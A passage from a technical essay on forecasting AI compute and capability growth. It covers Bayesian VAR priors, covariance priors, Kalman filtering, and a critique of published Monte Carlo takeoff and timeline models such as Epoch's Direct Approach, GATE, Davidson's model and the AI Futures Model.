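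If this coefficient measures how much of one quarter's compute growth carries over into the next, the prior also changes the long-run multiplier of a compute shock, 1/(1 − coefficient). The last column below gives this multiplier at the coefficient's posterior mean.

| Prior standard deviation (illustrative) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
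| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| No prior | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.0 |

### The Minnesota prior

The most common prior for VARs is the Minnesota prior, which Litterman, Thomas Doan and Christopher Sims developed in Minnesota. It starts from the assumption that every series follows a random walk with drift. In a VAR in levels, the coefficient on a series' own previous value therefore has a prior mean of 1, and all other lag coefficients have a prior mean of 0. In a VAR in growth rates, every lag coefficient has a prior mean of 0. If the data contain little information about the lag coefficients, the forecast stays close to the random-walk baseline.

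The prior standard deviations express how far each coefficient might be from its mean. For the effect of lag k of series j on series i, a common choice is

λ × w × s_i / (k × s_j).

The overall tightness λ applies to every coefficient, and a smaller value makes the prior tighter. Dividing by k makes the prior tighter for distant lags. The factor w is 1 for a series' own lags and smaller for the lags of other series. The typical shock sizes s_i and s_j adjust for the units of the two series. *Bayesian vector autoregressive analysis of macroeconomic and transport influences* (2022) uses a prior with the same components to study traffic accidents.

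Because the prior tightens around zero at longer lags, the number of lags matters less. Cutting a VAR off after two lags means assuming that the third lag certainly has no effect, even though the second might. Litterman recommends including as many lags as the computer can handle, with a prior that pulls the coefficients on distant lags towards zero.

The factor w matters most for a joint forecast. In the previous section's worked example, last quarter's compute growth affects capability growth with a coefficient of 0.3, and the shocks have standard deviations of 0.20 OOM for compute and 0.14 for capability. With λ at 0.2 and w at 0.5, the prior standard deviation for this coefficient is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.14/0.20 = 0.07, so the true value of 0.3 is more than four prior standard deviations from zero. Even if the least-squares estimates from 13 quarters were exactly right, this prior would shrink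 the effect to about 0.05. A forecast based on it would greatly understate the effect of a compute slowdown on later capability.

Sims, Litterman and Doan (1986), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, report the same damping in macroeconomic forecasts. They forecast ten economic series more accurately with this kind of prior than with separate equations for each series. The prior damped the responses of one variable to another, although the estimates still showed considerable interaction. A model can therefore forecast each series well while understating the dependence between them.

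A forecaster who cares about the dependence can set w close to 1 for the effect of compute on capability, or centre that coefficient on a positive value supported by outside evidence, such as training runs that vary compute while keeping the method fixed. *Bayesian Optimization of Hyperparameters from Noisy Marginal Likelihood Estimates* (2020) points out that a separate w breaks conjugacy, the property that lets a forecaster calculate the posterior from a formula instead of by simulation. With two series and 13 quarters, simulation is quick enough that this is a poor reason to leave w out.

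### Choosing the tightness

A forecaster can set λ by judgement, but most economists let the data influence it through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for a given λ, averaged over the coefficient values the prior allows. The marginal likelihood is low if the prior is so loose that it spreads probability over many datasets that did not occur, or so tight that it rules out patterns in the observed data.

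One option is to use the λ with the highest marginal likelihood. Another is the hierarchical approach, which gives λ its own prior. The forecast then averages over many values of λ, weighted by how well each fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) use this approach in *Priors for the Long Run*, taking it from their earlier work. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) reports very similar results from the two methods on a large database of monthly US series.

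That agreement probably won't hold with a dozen quarters of data, because so short a series contains little information about λ. In the example with one coefficient, the estimate of 0.8 is most probable if the prior standard deviation is 0.69, which gives a posterior mean of 0.60. But the estimate is at least about 60% as probable under any prior standard deviation between 0.2 and 2.0 as it is under 0.69, and the posterior mean across that range runs from 0.16 to 0.77. If the estimate had been 0.3, less than its standard error, the best prior standard deviation would have been zero and the method would have shrunk the estimate to zero. A real VAR has several coefficients that provide information about the same λ, which helps somewhat.

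The hierarchical choice is therefore better for AI series, since it carries the uncertainty about λ into the forecast. It still requires judgement, because the prior on λ will itself have a large influence.

The criterion used to choose how tight the prior is matters even with more data. *Subspace Shrinkage in Conjugate Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2021) found that the marginal likelihood selects much tighter Minnesota priors than BIC, a simpler criterion that penalises the number of parameters, and that the gap is widest in small and medium models. *Sparse Bayesian vector autoregressions in huge dimensions* (2017) shows that a very tight Minnesota prior gives coefficients close to zero regardless of the data.

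### The covariance matrix

Shocks to compute and capability in the same quarter may be correlated, and short series provide even less information about this correlation than about the lags. Suppose the sample correlation is 0.35 in 13 independent observations. The standard calculation transforms it to arctanh(0.35) = 0.365, which has a standard error of 1/√(13 − 3) = 0.316. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.76. The chance that both series exceed their median forecasts in the next quarter is 21% at the lower end of this interval and 39% at the upper end. With the same sample correlation, the interval would need about 32 quarters of data, or eight years, to exclude zero.

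The traditional prior for a covariance matrix is the inverse-Wishart distribution. Its scale matrix sets the typical size of the variances, and its degrees of freedom set how concentrated the prior is. *Global-local shrinkage priors for modeling random effects* (2026) uses this prior because it is conjugate, which makes computation fast, though the paper calls the main alternative more flexible.

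Alvarez, Niemi and Simpson (2014), in *Bayesian Inference for a Covariance Matrix*, describe three weaknesses of the inverse-Wishart prior. One number controls the uncertainty about every variance. The prior gives very little probability to variances near zero. It also ties the correlations to the variances, so large variances come with correlations near −1 or +1, and small variances with correlations near 0.

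Alvarez and colleagues tested the inverse-Wishart prior on simulated data with known correlations. When the true standard deviations were small relative to the prior, it pulled the estimated correlation strongly towards zero, even if the true correlation was almost 1. With standard deviations of 0.01, the bias was still large after 250 observations. In real data on bird counts, the estimated correlations between species depended on whether the counts were totals or averages per survey, which differ only in units.

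The same mistake is easy to make with AI series, because their quarterly growth in OOM is a small number. The default inverse-Wishart prior is scaled for variances of around 1. With 13 quarters, shock standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.14 OOM and a sample correlation of 0.35, it gives a posterior correlation of only about 0.09 and raises the standard deviations to about 0.34 and 0.31. Alvarez and colleagues suggest first rescaling every series to a variance of 1 if only the correlation matters.

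Otherwise they recommend separate priors for the standard deviations and the correlations. The usual choice for the correlations is the LKJ prior, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. According to *On equivalence of the LKJ distribution and the restricted Wishart distribution* (2018), it is the default in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian estimation. Its density is proportional to the determinant of the correlation matrix raised to the power η − 1. For two series with correlation ρ, this is (1 − ρ²)^(η − 1), so η = 1 makes every correlation equally likely and larger values of η give more weight to correlations near zero.

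The LKJ prior with η = 1 is uniform over correlation matrices, so with three or more series it already favours small correlations for each pair. Alvarez and colleagues left the LKJ prior out of their comparison because this concentration becomes strong above ten dimensions. In an analysis of handwriting samples, *Bayesian Handwriting Evidence Evaluation using MANOVA via Fourier-Based Extracted Features* (2026) found that a model with the LKJ prior was generally more robust than one with the inverse-Wishart prior.

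The next table applies several priors to the same invented data, 13 quarters with a sample correlation of 0.35. The calculations treat average growth as known and, for the separate priors, use vague priors on the standard deviations.

| Prior | Posterior mean of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Inverse-Wishart default, growth in OOM | 0.09 |
| Inverse-Wishart default, rescaled series | 0.32 |
| LKJ, η = 1 | 0.28 |
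| LKJ, η = 4 | 0.21 |
| LKJ, η = 10 | 0.13 |
| Centred on 0.5, with 95% of its probability between −0.04 and 0.81 | 0.40 |

Changing the correlation affects the probability of joint extremes more than it affects the averages. The chance that both series exceed their 95th percentiles in the same quarter is 0.36% at a correlation of 0.09 and 0.94% at 0.40.

The prior in the last row is a normal distribution on arctanh(ρ). A forecaster who believes, for example, that investment raises both compute and capability needs a prior like this, because the LKJ prior is symmetric around zero and can't give positive correlations more weight than negative ones. An inverse-Wishart prior can, if its scale matrix includes a positive covariance, but it still makes the correlations and variances dependent.

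### Long-run growth

For forecasts several years ahead, the prior on long-run growth usually matters most, because an error in the growth rate accumulates every quarter. Suppose the ECI has gained an average of 3.5 points a quarter over 12 quarters, with independent quarterly shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average is 2/√12 = 0.58. An illustrative prior with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.3, perhaps based on slower growth in earlier years, gives a posterior mean of 2.7 points a quarter.

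The prior lowers the one-quarter-ahead forecast by 0.8 points, less than half the size of a typical shock. It lowers the forecast gain over five years from 70 ± 24 points to 54 ± 17 (90% intervals). A short backtest could not show whether the prior was a good choice, because the prior barely changes the forecasts for the first few quarters.

Forecasters can also choose a strong prior on growth without noticing. In a VAR in growth rates with one lag, long-run growth is the constant divided by (1 − the lag coefficient). With a constant of 0.0875 OOM and a coefficient of 0.5, compute grows by 0.175 OOM a quarter, or 5× a year. Keep the constant and change the coefficient to 0.3 or 0.7, and the result is 3.2× or 15× a year. Vague priors on the constant and the coefficient are therefore a strange prior on growth. It is safer to rewrite the equation as

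growth − μ = a × (previous growth − μ) + shock,

where μ is long-run growth, and to put the prior on μ directly.

A VAR in levels has a related problem, which Giannone and colleagues illustrate with one series, y_t = c + ρy_{t−1} + shock, where ρ now stands for persistence. If ρ is not 1, the model without shocks predicts a curve from the first observation to the long-run average c/(1 − ρ). Standard estimation does not penalise parameters that put the first observation far from that average, so the fitted model can treat slow random movements as part of the predicted curve. With more series and lags, the curves become more complicated.

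A VAR with seven series and five lags was fitted to US data from 1955 to 1994. With no informative prior, the estimates implied that anyone who knew the coefficients in 1955 could have predicted most of the rise and fall in interest rates. The Minnesota prior at conventional tightness hardly changed this. A VAR in levels fitted to 15 quarters of AI data could just as easily fit a chance run of rapid progress as a predictable acceleration and extrapolate it.

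One solution is a prior based on theory about the long run. The forecaster lists the combinations of series that probably share a trend and those that probably stay stable. In macroeconomics, for example, output, consumption and investment grow together, while the ratios of consumption and investment to output stay roughly constant. The prior then assumes that the initial value of each combination has little effect on later growth. This assumption is weaker for the stable combinations than for the trending ones, because a ratio that has strayed from its average should help predict growth. A forecaster can implement the prior by adding one artificial observation to the data for each combination.

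On US data, forecasts made with this prior were more accurate than those from standard Bayesian VARs, especially at long horizons. Applied to compute and capability, the prior would make a stable long-run relation between them plausible without imposing it. However, AI forecasters have nothing comparable to the broadly agreed theories that economists have about those ratios.

The width of the prior also depends on the choice of units, because the reference version sets the prior standard deviation in inverse proportion to the starting value of each combination. The base-10 logarithm of 10²⁵ FLOP is 25, but it is 1 if compute is measured in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the prior on the effect of compute's level 25 times as wide. The zero of the ECI is also arbitrary, so a forecaster has to set the tightness for each combination deliberately.

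### True capability and missing compute as unknowns

A state-space model can fill in undisclosed compute as well as quarters without a release. It has two parts. The state equation is the VAR, applied to the true values of log compute and capability in every quarter. The measurement equations link those values to the data:

published score = true capability + shared error + individual error,

compute estimate = true log compute + error.

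A quarter without a new leading model has no score equation, and a model whose developer doesn't disclose compute has no compute equation. The forecaster estimates the missing values from neighbouring data and the dynamics.

The standard method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the next quarter and correcting the prediction when data arrive. Suppose the prediction for true capability has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error in a new score has a standard deviation of 2. The filter moves the estimate 3²/(3² + 2²) = 69% of the way from the prediction to the score. If the score is 5 points above the prediction, the estimate rises by 3.5 points, and its standard deviation falls to 1.7.

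The same score also changes the estimate of undisclosed compute. Suppose the predicted log compute has a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM, and its prediction error correlates at 0.5 with the error for capability. The covariance is 0.5 × 3 × 0.30 = 0.45, so the surprise raises the compute estimate by 0.45/13 × 5 = 0.17 OOM, a factor of about 1.5. But the standard deviation of compute falls only from 0.30 to 0.27, so capability scores are weak evidence about compute even if the correlation is right. The calculation assumes that correlation, and the scores can't be used to confirm it.

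These steps hold the variances and correlations fixed. A full Bayesian analysis estimates them together with the true values, usually with a sampling program such as Stan. Short series can't reliably separate measurement error from real shocks, so the forecaster should take the size of the measurement errors from outside the time series. The obvious sources are the ECI's posterior draws and METR's resamples. An error common to many scores, such as an error in the distance between the ECI's two anchor models, enters the analysis as a single unknown that affects all of those scores.

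Whether compute is disclosed depends on the developer and the date, so the model also needs a term for how undisclosed compute differs from the trend. The data cannot determine this term, so a forecaster might give it a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, then repeat the analysis with means of −0.3 and +0.3.

### Simulating the predictive distribution

The forecast itself comes from simulation, which averages over the uncertainty about the parameters, the current state and the future.

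1. Draw one complete set of parameters from the posterior, including long-run growth, the lag coefficients, the covariance matrix and the elasticity γ. Keep the values from one draw together, because their errors offset each other.
2. Draw the measurement errors that go with these parameters, and subtract them from the published figures to get the true current levels of compute and capability. Where compute is missing, draw its value from the state-space model. Errors shared by several models must take the same value for all of them.
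3. Draw a pair of shocks for each future quarter. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal numbers, the compute shock is s₁z₁ and the capability shock is s₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation from step 1.
4. Iterate the VAR from the current levels, one quarter at a time, to the end of the forecast. Calculate algorithmic efficiency along the path.
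5. Repeat from step 1 several thousand times and save every path in full.

To predict a score that Epoch AI will publish, the forecaster also adds a new measurement error to the simulated capability. With 10,000 paths, the simulation error for an event with a 1% probability is about 0.1 percentage points.

The forecaster can estimate the probability of a joint event, such as capability passing a given level before compute passes a legal threshold, as the share of saved paths in which it occurs. To study a slowdown, the forecaster can fix the future path of compute and calculate the rest. *Conditional Projection by Means of Kalman Filtering* shows that the filter can do this for linear conditions, and that its results can also be used to test how likely the assumed path was. If a slowdown is very improbable under the model, the capability forecast relies on dynamics estimated from data that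 contain nothing similar.

### Shrinkage without a prior

Forecasters who prefer not to specify priors can use penalised regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients and gives the same estimate as a normal prior centred on zero. In the earlier example, the ridge penalty that matches the prior gives 0.16 again. *Arctic Amplification of Anthropogenic Forcing* (2020), which fits a Bayesian VAR to climate data, draws this parallel and compares choosing λ to choosing a penalty by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit.

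The Lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead. This sets many of them to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the large ones that matter. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, study a method that avoids this shrinkage. It repeats a ridge regression, each time putting heavier penalties on the coefficients that came out small. The method did well against the Lasso and its variants in their simulations, and it did particularly well in forecasts of US inflation one month ahead.

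With few observations, setting coefficients to exactly zero makes the result depend on sampling noise. For a single coefficient, the repeated ridge method returns zero if the least-squares estimate b is below a threshold 2√κ, where κ is the penalty, and otherwise returns (b + √(b² − 4κ))/2. With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.79 gives zero and an estimate of 0.80 gives 0.40. If the standard error is 0.4, the difference between those estimates is well within sampling error, but it determines whether the forecast includes any effect of compute on capability. With a normal prior, the same difference would change the resulting coefficient by less than 0.01.

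The theoretical guarantees in Cubadda and colleagues also require a growing sample. Thirteen quarters are too few to choose a penalty reliably by cross-validation. Penalised regression by itself also gives only a single set of coefficients, with no distribution to draw from in step 1. Resampling the data can supply one, but resampling 13 quarters can't produce a shock larger than any in the data. Penalised estimates are useful mainly for comparison with the Bayesian ones.

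### Checking the priors and reporting several

Before fitting the model, a forecaster can check the priors by running the simulation with parameters drawn from the prior instead of the posterior. If many of the simulated histories look absurd, the prior needs to change. A seemingly cautious standard deviation of 1 for a series' own lag coefficient makes 32% of the draws explosive, with growth rates that diverge over time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none are explosive.

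The check should also cover the dependence between quantities. Alvarez and colleagues plotted 10,000 draws from each of their covariance priors, which made the link between variances and correlations under the inverse-Wishart easy to see. For AI series, the forecaster should look at the simulated correlation between compute and capability after one and five years, and how often simulated efficiency falls for years at a time.

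After fitting, the forecaster can check whether the data conflict with the prior. In the one-coefficient example, the estimate under the prior has mean 0 and, including sampling error, a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45. An estimate at least 0.8 from zero would occur about 7% of the time, so the conflict is mild. A rarer result would be a reason to reconsider the prior, though with a standard error of 0.4 only a badly wrong prior would fail this check.

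The published forecast should include results under several reasonable priors. The most important alternatives are a looser prior on the effect of compute on capability, priors on the correlation of shocks that favour positive values or centre on zero, and priors on long-run growth based on the recent trend or on a longer history. The forecaster should vary these together as well as one at a time, because their effects can add up. For example, a fast-growth prior combined with a positive correlation raises the chance of extreme joint outcomes more than either does alone.

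The differences between these priors matter little for a decision that comes out the same under all of them. If the decision changes, the forecaster should say which prior it depends on and publish the results for each prior separately. The forecaster can also publish a weighted average, as long as the weights are stated so that a reader with better information about long-run growth can change them.

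## Simulation models that build the dependence in by assumption

Most published forecasts of AI progress use Monte Carlo simulation. Their developers write equations for how compute, algorithms and capability develop, choose a distribution for each input, and run the equations thousands of times with random inputs. They assume the dependence between quantities rather than estimating it from time series, by correlating the inputs when they draw them or by writing equations in which one quantity responds to another.

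A model's equations can create a strong correlation between its outputs even when the forecaster draws every input independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth in research spending has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and adds one for one to the growth of both compute and efficiency. Each of these also has an independent influence with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation between compute growth and efficiency growth is then 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.69, although the forecaster never chose that figure.

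### Independent draws in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, first published in 2023, has few such links. For each simulated year, it multiplies three quantities: dollars spent on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency relative to 2022. Transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution) becomes achievable when the product exceeds a required number of FLOP. The default settings give a 57% probability by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The 10th percentile for arrival is 2025, which has already passed.

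The specification draws each input separately, although a few equations connect them afterwards. For example, spending growth slows as the cost of a training run approaches a maximum share of world output, and faster hardware progress shortens the working life of each chip. But nothing in the specification makes algorithms improve faster when spending rises.

This omission has a fairly small effect on the uncertainty in effective compute. The distributions in the specification imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 OOM a year for algorithmic progress but only 0.06 for spending growth. A correlation of 0.5 between them would widen their combined spread by about a tenth, because nearly all of that spread comes from algorithmic progress.

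The independent draws distort the FLOP requirement more. Epoch AI derives it from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls with its size and training data. One term is A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. The simulation draws A around 306 with a standard deviation of 25, and α around 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Researchers estimate A and α from the same training runs, so an error in one should offset the error in the other. If α is 0.39, for example, A has to be about 970 to keep the predicted error of a model with 10¹⁰ parameters the same. Independent draws almost never produce that pair, so many of the simulated scaling laws don't fit the training runs used to estimate the original.

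Epoch AI cautions that a model of this type could give a wider distribution than one with economic feedback and may overstate the chance of very long timelines.

### Feedback through investment and research

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adds this feedback. As AI automates more work, output and investment rise. The investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, and AI does a growing share of that research. Compute and efficiency therefore accelerate together.

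The Monte Carlo results show why a reader needs whole simulated paths. With Davidson's own input distributions, AI automates 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks by 2038 in the median case and all of them by 2043. These medians are five years apart, but the median length of the transition, measured within each run, is 2.9 years. Slow transitions stretch far into the future, which widens the gap between the two medians. Coefficient Giving's report also plots the date of full automation against the speed of takeoff, which shows a dependence that two separate lists of percentiles would not show.

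Davidson's inputs are now old. According to the AI Futures Model, discussed below, compute and algorithmic progress have both been faster than he expected, and updating his model moves its median for AGI (AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks) from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster should expect errors in the same direction if one investment boom drives both quantities, though two such errors don't establish a correlation.

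*GATE* (2025), another Epoch AI model, goes further and lets the simulated economy choose how much to invest. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. The growth rate of hardware efficiency H is

g_H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ),

where I is research spending, λ measures the returns to spending, φ measures how quickly further gains become harder, and θ is a constant. Software efficiency follows an equation of the same form. Anything that makes AI more profitable raises spending on all these inputs at once, so compute and efficiency depend on each other through the planner's decisions.

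The parameters depend on each other too. Epoch AI calculates θ from the other values so that hardware efficiency initially grows at 27.5% a year when spending is $100 billion and λ is 0.14. If a user raises λ to 0.25 without changing θ, initial growth rises by a factor of (10¹¹)^0.11, or about 16, to roughly 450% a year. A simulation that drew λ and θ independently would therefore produce many histories inconsistent with the growth rate used to set θ.

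Users of *GATE* can set parameters one by one or choose preset bundles, such as every parameter at its 5th or 95th percentile. Such a bundle gives one scenario, not the 5th or 95th percentile of the outcome, because independent parameters would almost never all be extreme at once.

An optional setting makes the model's planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires. The planner considers several possible curves and discards those that events contradict, but the true curve always leads to full automation. The setting therefore shows how uncertainty affects investment and can't be used to estimate the probability that automation will stall. Epoch AI recommends using the model for broad qualitative patterns and describes its quantitative predictions as much less reliable, partly because the optimisation sometimes fails.

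### The AI Futures Model and its predecessor

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model treats METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute. In the model, better AI speeds up coding and later improves "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and both make algorithmic efficiency grow faster. The compute available for experiments limits how much the extra labour can achieve.

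This model uses both kinds of dependence, since its equations link compute, efficiency and capability, and its developers also specify correlations between the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. As a result, runs in which a superhuman coder arrives early also tend to have a fast takeoff. The feedback from research taste is at least as strong as in the group's previous model in 17% of all runs, compared with 35% of the runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027.

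Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, doubts that this correlation is right. He reasons that if AGI arrives late, the world will have accumulated far more compute by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. No existing data can settle this disagreement over the sign of the dependence.

The previous model belonged to *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of April 2025. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the resulting curve had little empirical support, fitted METR's past data badly when extended backwards, and largely determined the forecast whatever the other inputs were.

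The last objection is easy to check. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 10T. With an illustrative T of 4.5 months, the horizon grows from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours in 28 months. Starting from one second instead, it takes 39 months. A starting point 900 times lower therefore adds only 11 months, compared with 44 months if every doubling took 4.5. A simulation with this curve can include wide uncertainty about the current horizon and still produce a narrow range of dates.

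The developers accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but they defended accelerating growth. They argued that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen under exponential growth. That argument supports acceleration at some stage, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or justify making each doubling 10% shorter.

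The December 2025 model keeps an accelerating curve as its central case but predicts a superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one at median settings. The developers attribute about two years of the five to AI speeding up research less before that point. In the old model, they had unintentionally assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it accumulates, and they had incorrectly interpolated the speed-up between today's AI and a superhuman coder. Changing this assumption about dependence moved the median more than any revision of the separate inputs, and the change wasn't based on new data. A correction in January 2026 moved the new forecasts slightly later.

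### Horizon growth tied to compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues use far fewer equations, which makes it possible to see exactly where the dependence comes from. As in the accounting equation used earlier to infer efficiency, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, so it grows at γ × (g_C + g_A). They add an equation for how efficiency A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is experimental compute, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires

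g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

If experimental and training compute both grow at the rate g, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g, which is proportional to compute growth as long as γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth rates of both compute and the horizon between 2019 and 2025.

They forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They estimate the ratio from OpenAI's models and its research compute for 2018 to 2025, which they reconstruct from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Future compute follows OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. After that, compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate, while FLOP per dollar improves as fast as it did before 2025. Projected compute growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

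A one-month horizon at 80% reliability then arrives seven years later than on the old trend, compared with about four years later at 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth must come after the slowdown. With invented numbers, suppose the 50% horizon is two doublings short of a month when compute growth slows, each doubling has taken seven months, and horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate. The last two doublings take 42 months instead of 14, a delay of 28 months. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it has 4.3 doublings left and its delay is about 60 months.

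The delay is sensitive to the assumed link between compute and efficiency. In the same example, if growth fell to half its old rate instead of a third, the delay would be 30 months instead of 60. With the earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, efficiency supplies almost half of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency growth didn't respond to compute, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only 0.5/1.95, or 26%, instead of 50%.

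Other assumptions could move the result in either direction:

- Efficiency growth adjusts to the new rate of compute growth without delay. Near the steady state, halving compute growth doubles the time that adjustment takes, so a real slowdown would reach efficiency later than in the forecast.
- The return to compute, γ, stays constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let it decline as their data weakly suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.
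- Researchers are never the main constraint, which, as noted earlier, rules out a self-sustaining software acceleration.

The paper gives the delays as single figures without intervals and calls the scenario mainly illustrative. Its dates are also outdated, so the length of the delay under a given slowdown is the more useful result. METR's headline horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, just under 12 hours, is less than four doublings short of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, closing that gap takes 27 months, which would bring the trend date forward from 2029 to 2028.

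### How often a software acceleration occurs in simulation

Tadepalli asks whether AI research could accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human researchers, a question that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. In his model, this requires AI's capability and efficiency to grow at the same time. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and if it doesn't grow, the tasks left to humans will slow the research. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of compute used to run the AI, and if it doesn't grow, a fixed stock of compute will be spread over ever more tasks.

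Each condition becomes a ratio of growth rates, and the acceleration sustains itself only if both ratios exceed 1:

r_E = g_ν / g_R and r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R).

The numerator g_ν is growth in efficiency, and g_R is growth in research input, measured by the number of laboratory staff. If efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research input doubles, the next doubling of efficiency comes more easily than the last.

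The second ratio converts the time horizon into a share of tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and that the share of work in tasks longer than the horizon falls as a power of the horizon, with exponent k. At his baseline k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He multiplies horizon growth g_h by s, the share of that growth due to software, because compute is fixed in his scenario. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

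| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty resolved by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Research input growth g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Exponent for task lengths k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitutability of tasks σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software share s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Horizon growth g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

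Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year. The baselines give an efficiency ratio of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 and a capability ratio of 3.45. Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio exceeds 1 in 56% of draws, the capability ratio in 85%, and both in 49%. He stresses that 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an acceleration.

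The two ratios are slightly dependent because each draw uses the same g_R in both. This matters little here, since independent ratios would both exceed 1 in 0.56 × 0.85 = 48% of draws. With these separate probabilities, the joint probability must lie between 41% and 56%, whatever the dependence.

The 45% in the table is a Sobol index, which measures how much learning one input would reduce the variance of the outcome. Score each draw 1 if an acceleration occurs and 0 if not. When the share of ones is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which at 49% is 0.25. Now fix efficiency growth at one value, let the other inputs vary, and calculate the variance again. Averaging over all values of efficiency growth gives the variance that remains after learning it, and

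index = 1 − remaining variance / original variance.

Sorting the draws into fifths by efficiency growth gives a rough version of the index. Tadepalli reports an acceleration in 0% of draws in the slowest fifth and 85% in the fastest. With invented shares of 24%, 55% and 81% for the middle three, the average is 49%, which matches the share across all draws. The variances within the fifths are 0, 0.18, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13, which average 0.142. The total variance is 0.25, so the index is 1 − 0.142/0.25, or about 43%, close to the published 45%.

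The six indices add up to 61% of the variance. The remaining 39% comes from combinations of inputs, since whether a given efficiency growth rate is fast enough depends on how fast research input grew. Learning the other five inputs together would resolve 24% of the variance, so the other 76% involves efficiency growth, either alone or in combination with other inputs.

These percentages follow from the chosen distributions and the assumption that the inputs are independent. Tadepalli justifies drawing the inputs independently by saying that they come from unrelated data sources. But horizon growth comes from METR, the exponent k comes mainly from the lengths of METR's tasks, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated the software share using METR's horizons.

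The accounting equation links the software share to horizon growth: s = 1 − γ × g_C / g_h. Tadepalli's baseline s of 0.46 corresponds to horizon growth of about 1.26 a year, but he combines it with the faster growth of 1.93 since 2023. With γ at 0.454 and compute growing 4.5× a year, that faster growth implies an s of about 0.65, which raises the baseline capability ratio from 3.45 to 4.9. Using this higher s would change the 49% only a little, because capability is rarely the obstacle in his simulations.

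Errors in efficiency growth and research input could also be correlated, for instance if unusually fast hiring also produced unusually fast progress. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the 95% interval for r_E from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.54–2.1 but hardly change the share above 1, because the median is close to 1. The definition of research input matters more. Tadepalli's upper value for g_R, 1.15, comes from counting compute for experiments as an input alongside staff. With that value, r_E falls to 0.8 and the efficiency condition fails at baseline.

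Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, while Tadepalli leaves it out of his model and calls this a major limitation. His 49% is therefore not evidence against their assumption, nor are their projected delays evidence against a software acceleration.

### Joining chosen distributions with a copula

A forecaster who has a distribution for each quantity but no equations to connect them can use a copula, a function that adds dependence without changing the marginals. It works on percentiles. If F and G give the percentiles of compute growth x and efficiency growth y, the joint distribution is

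P(compute growth ≤ x and efficiency growth ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where C is the copula. Every joint distribution can be written this way, so choosing the marginals and choosing the dependence are separate tasks.

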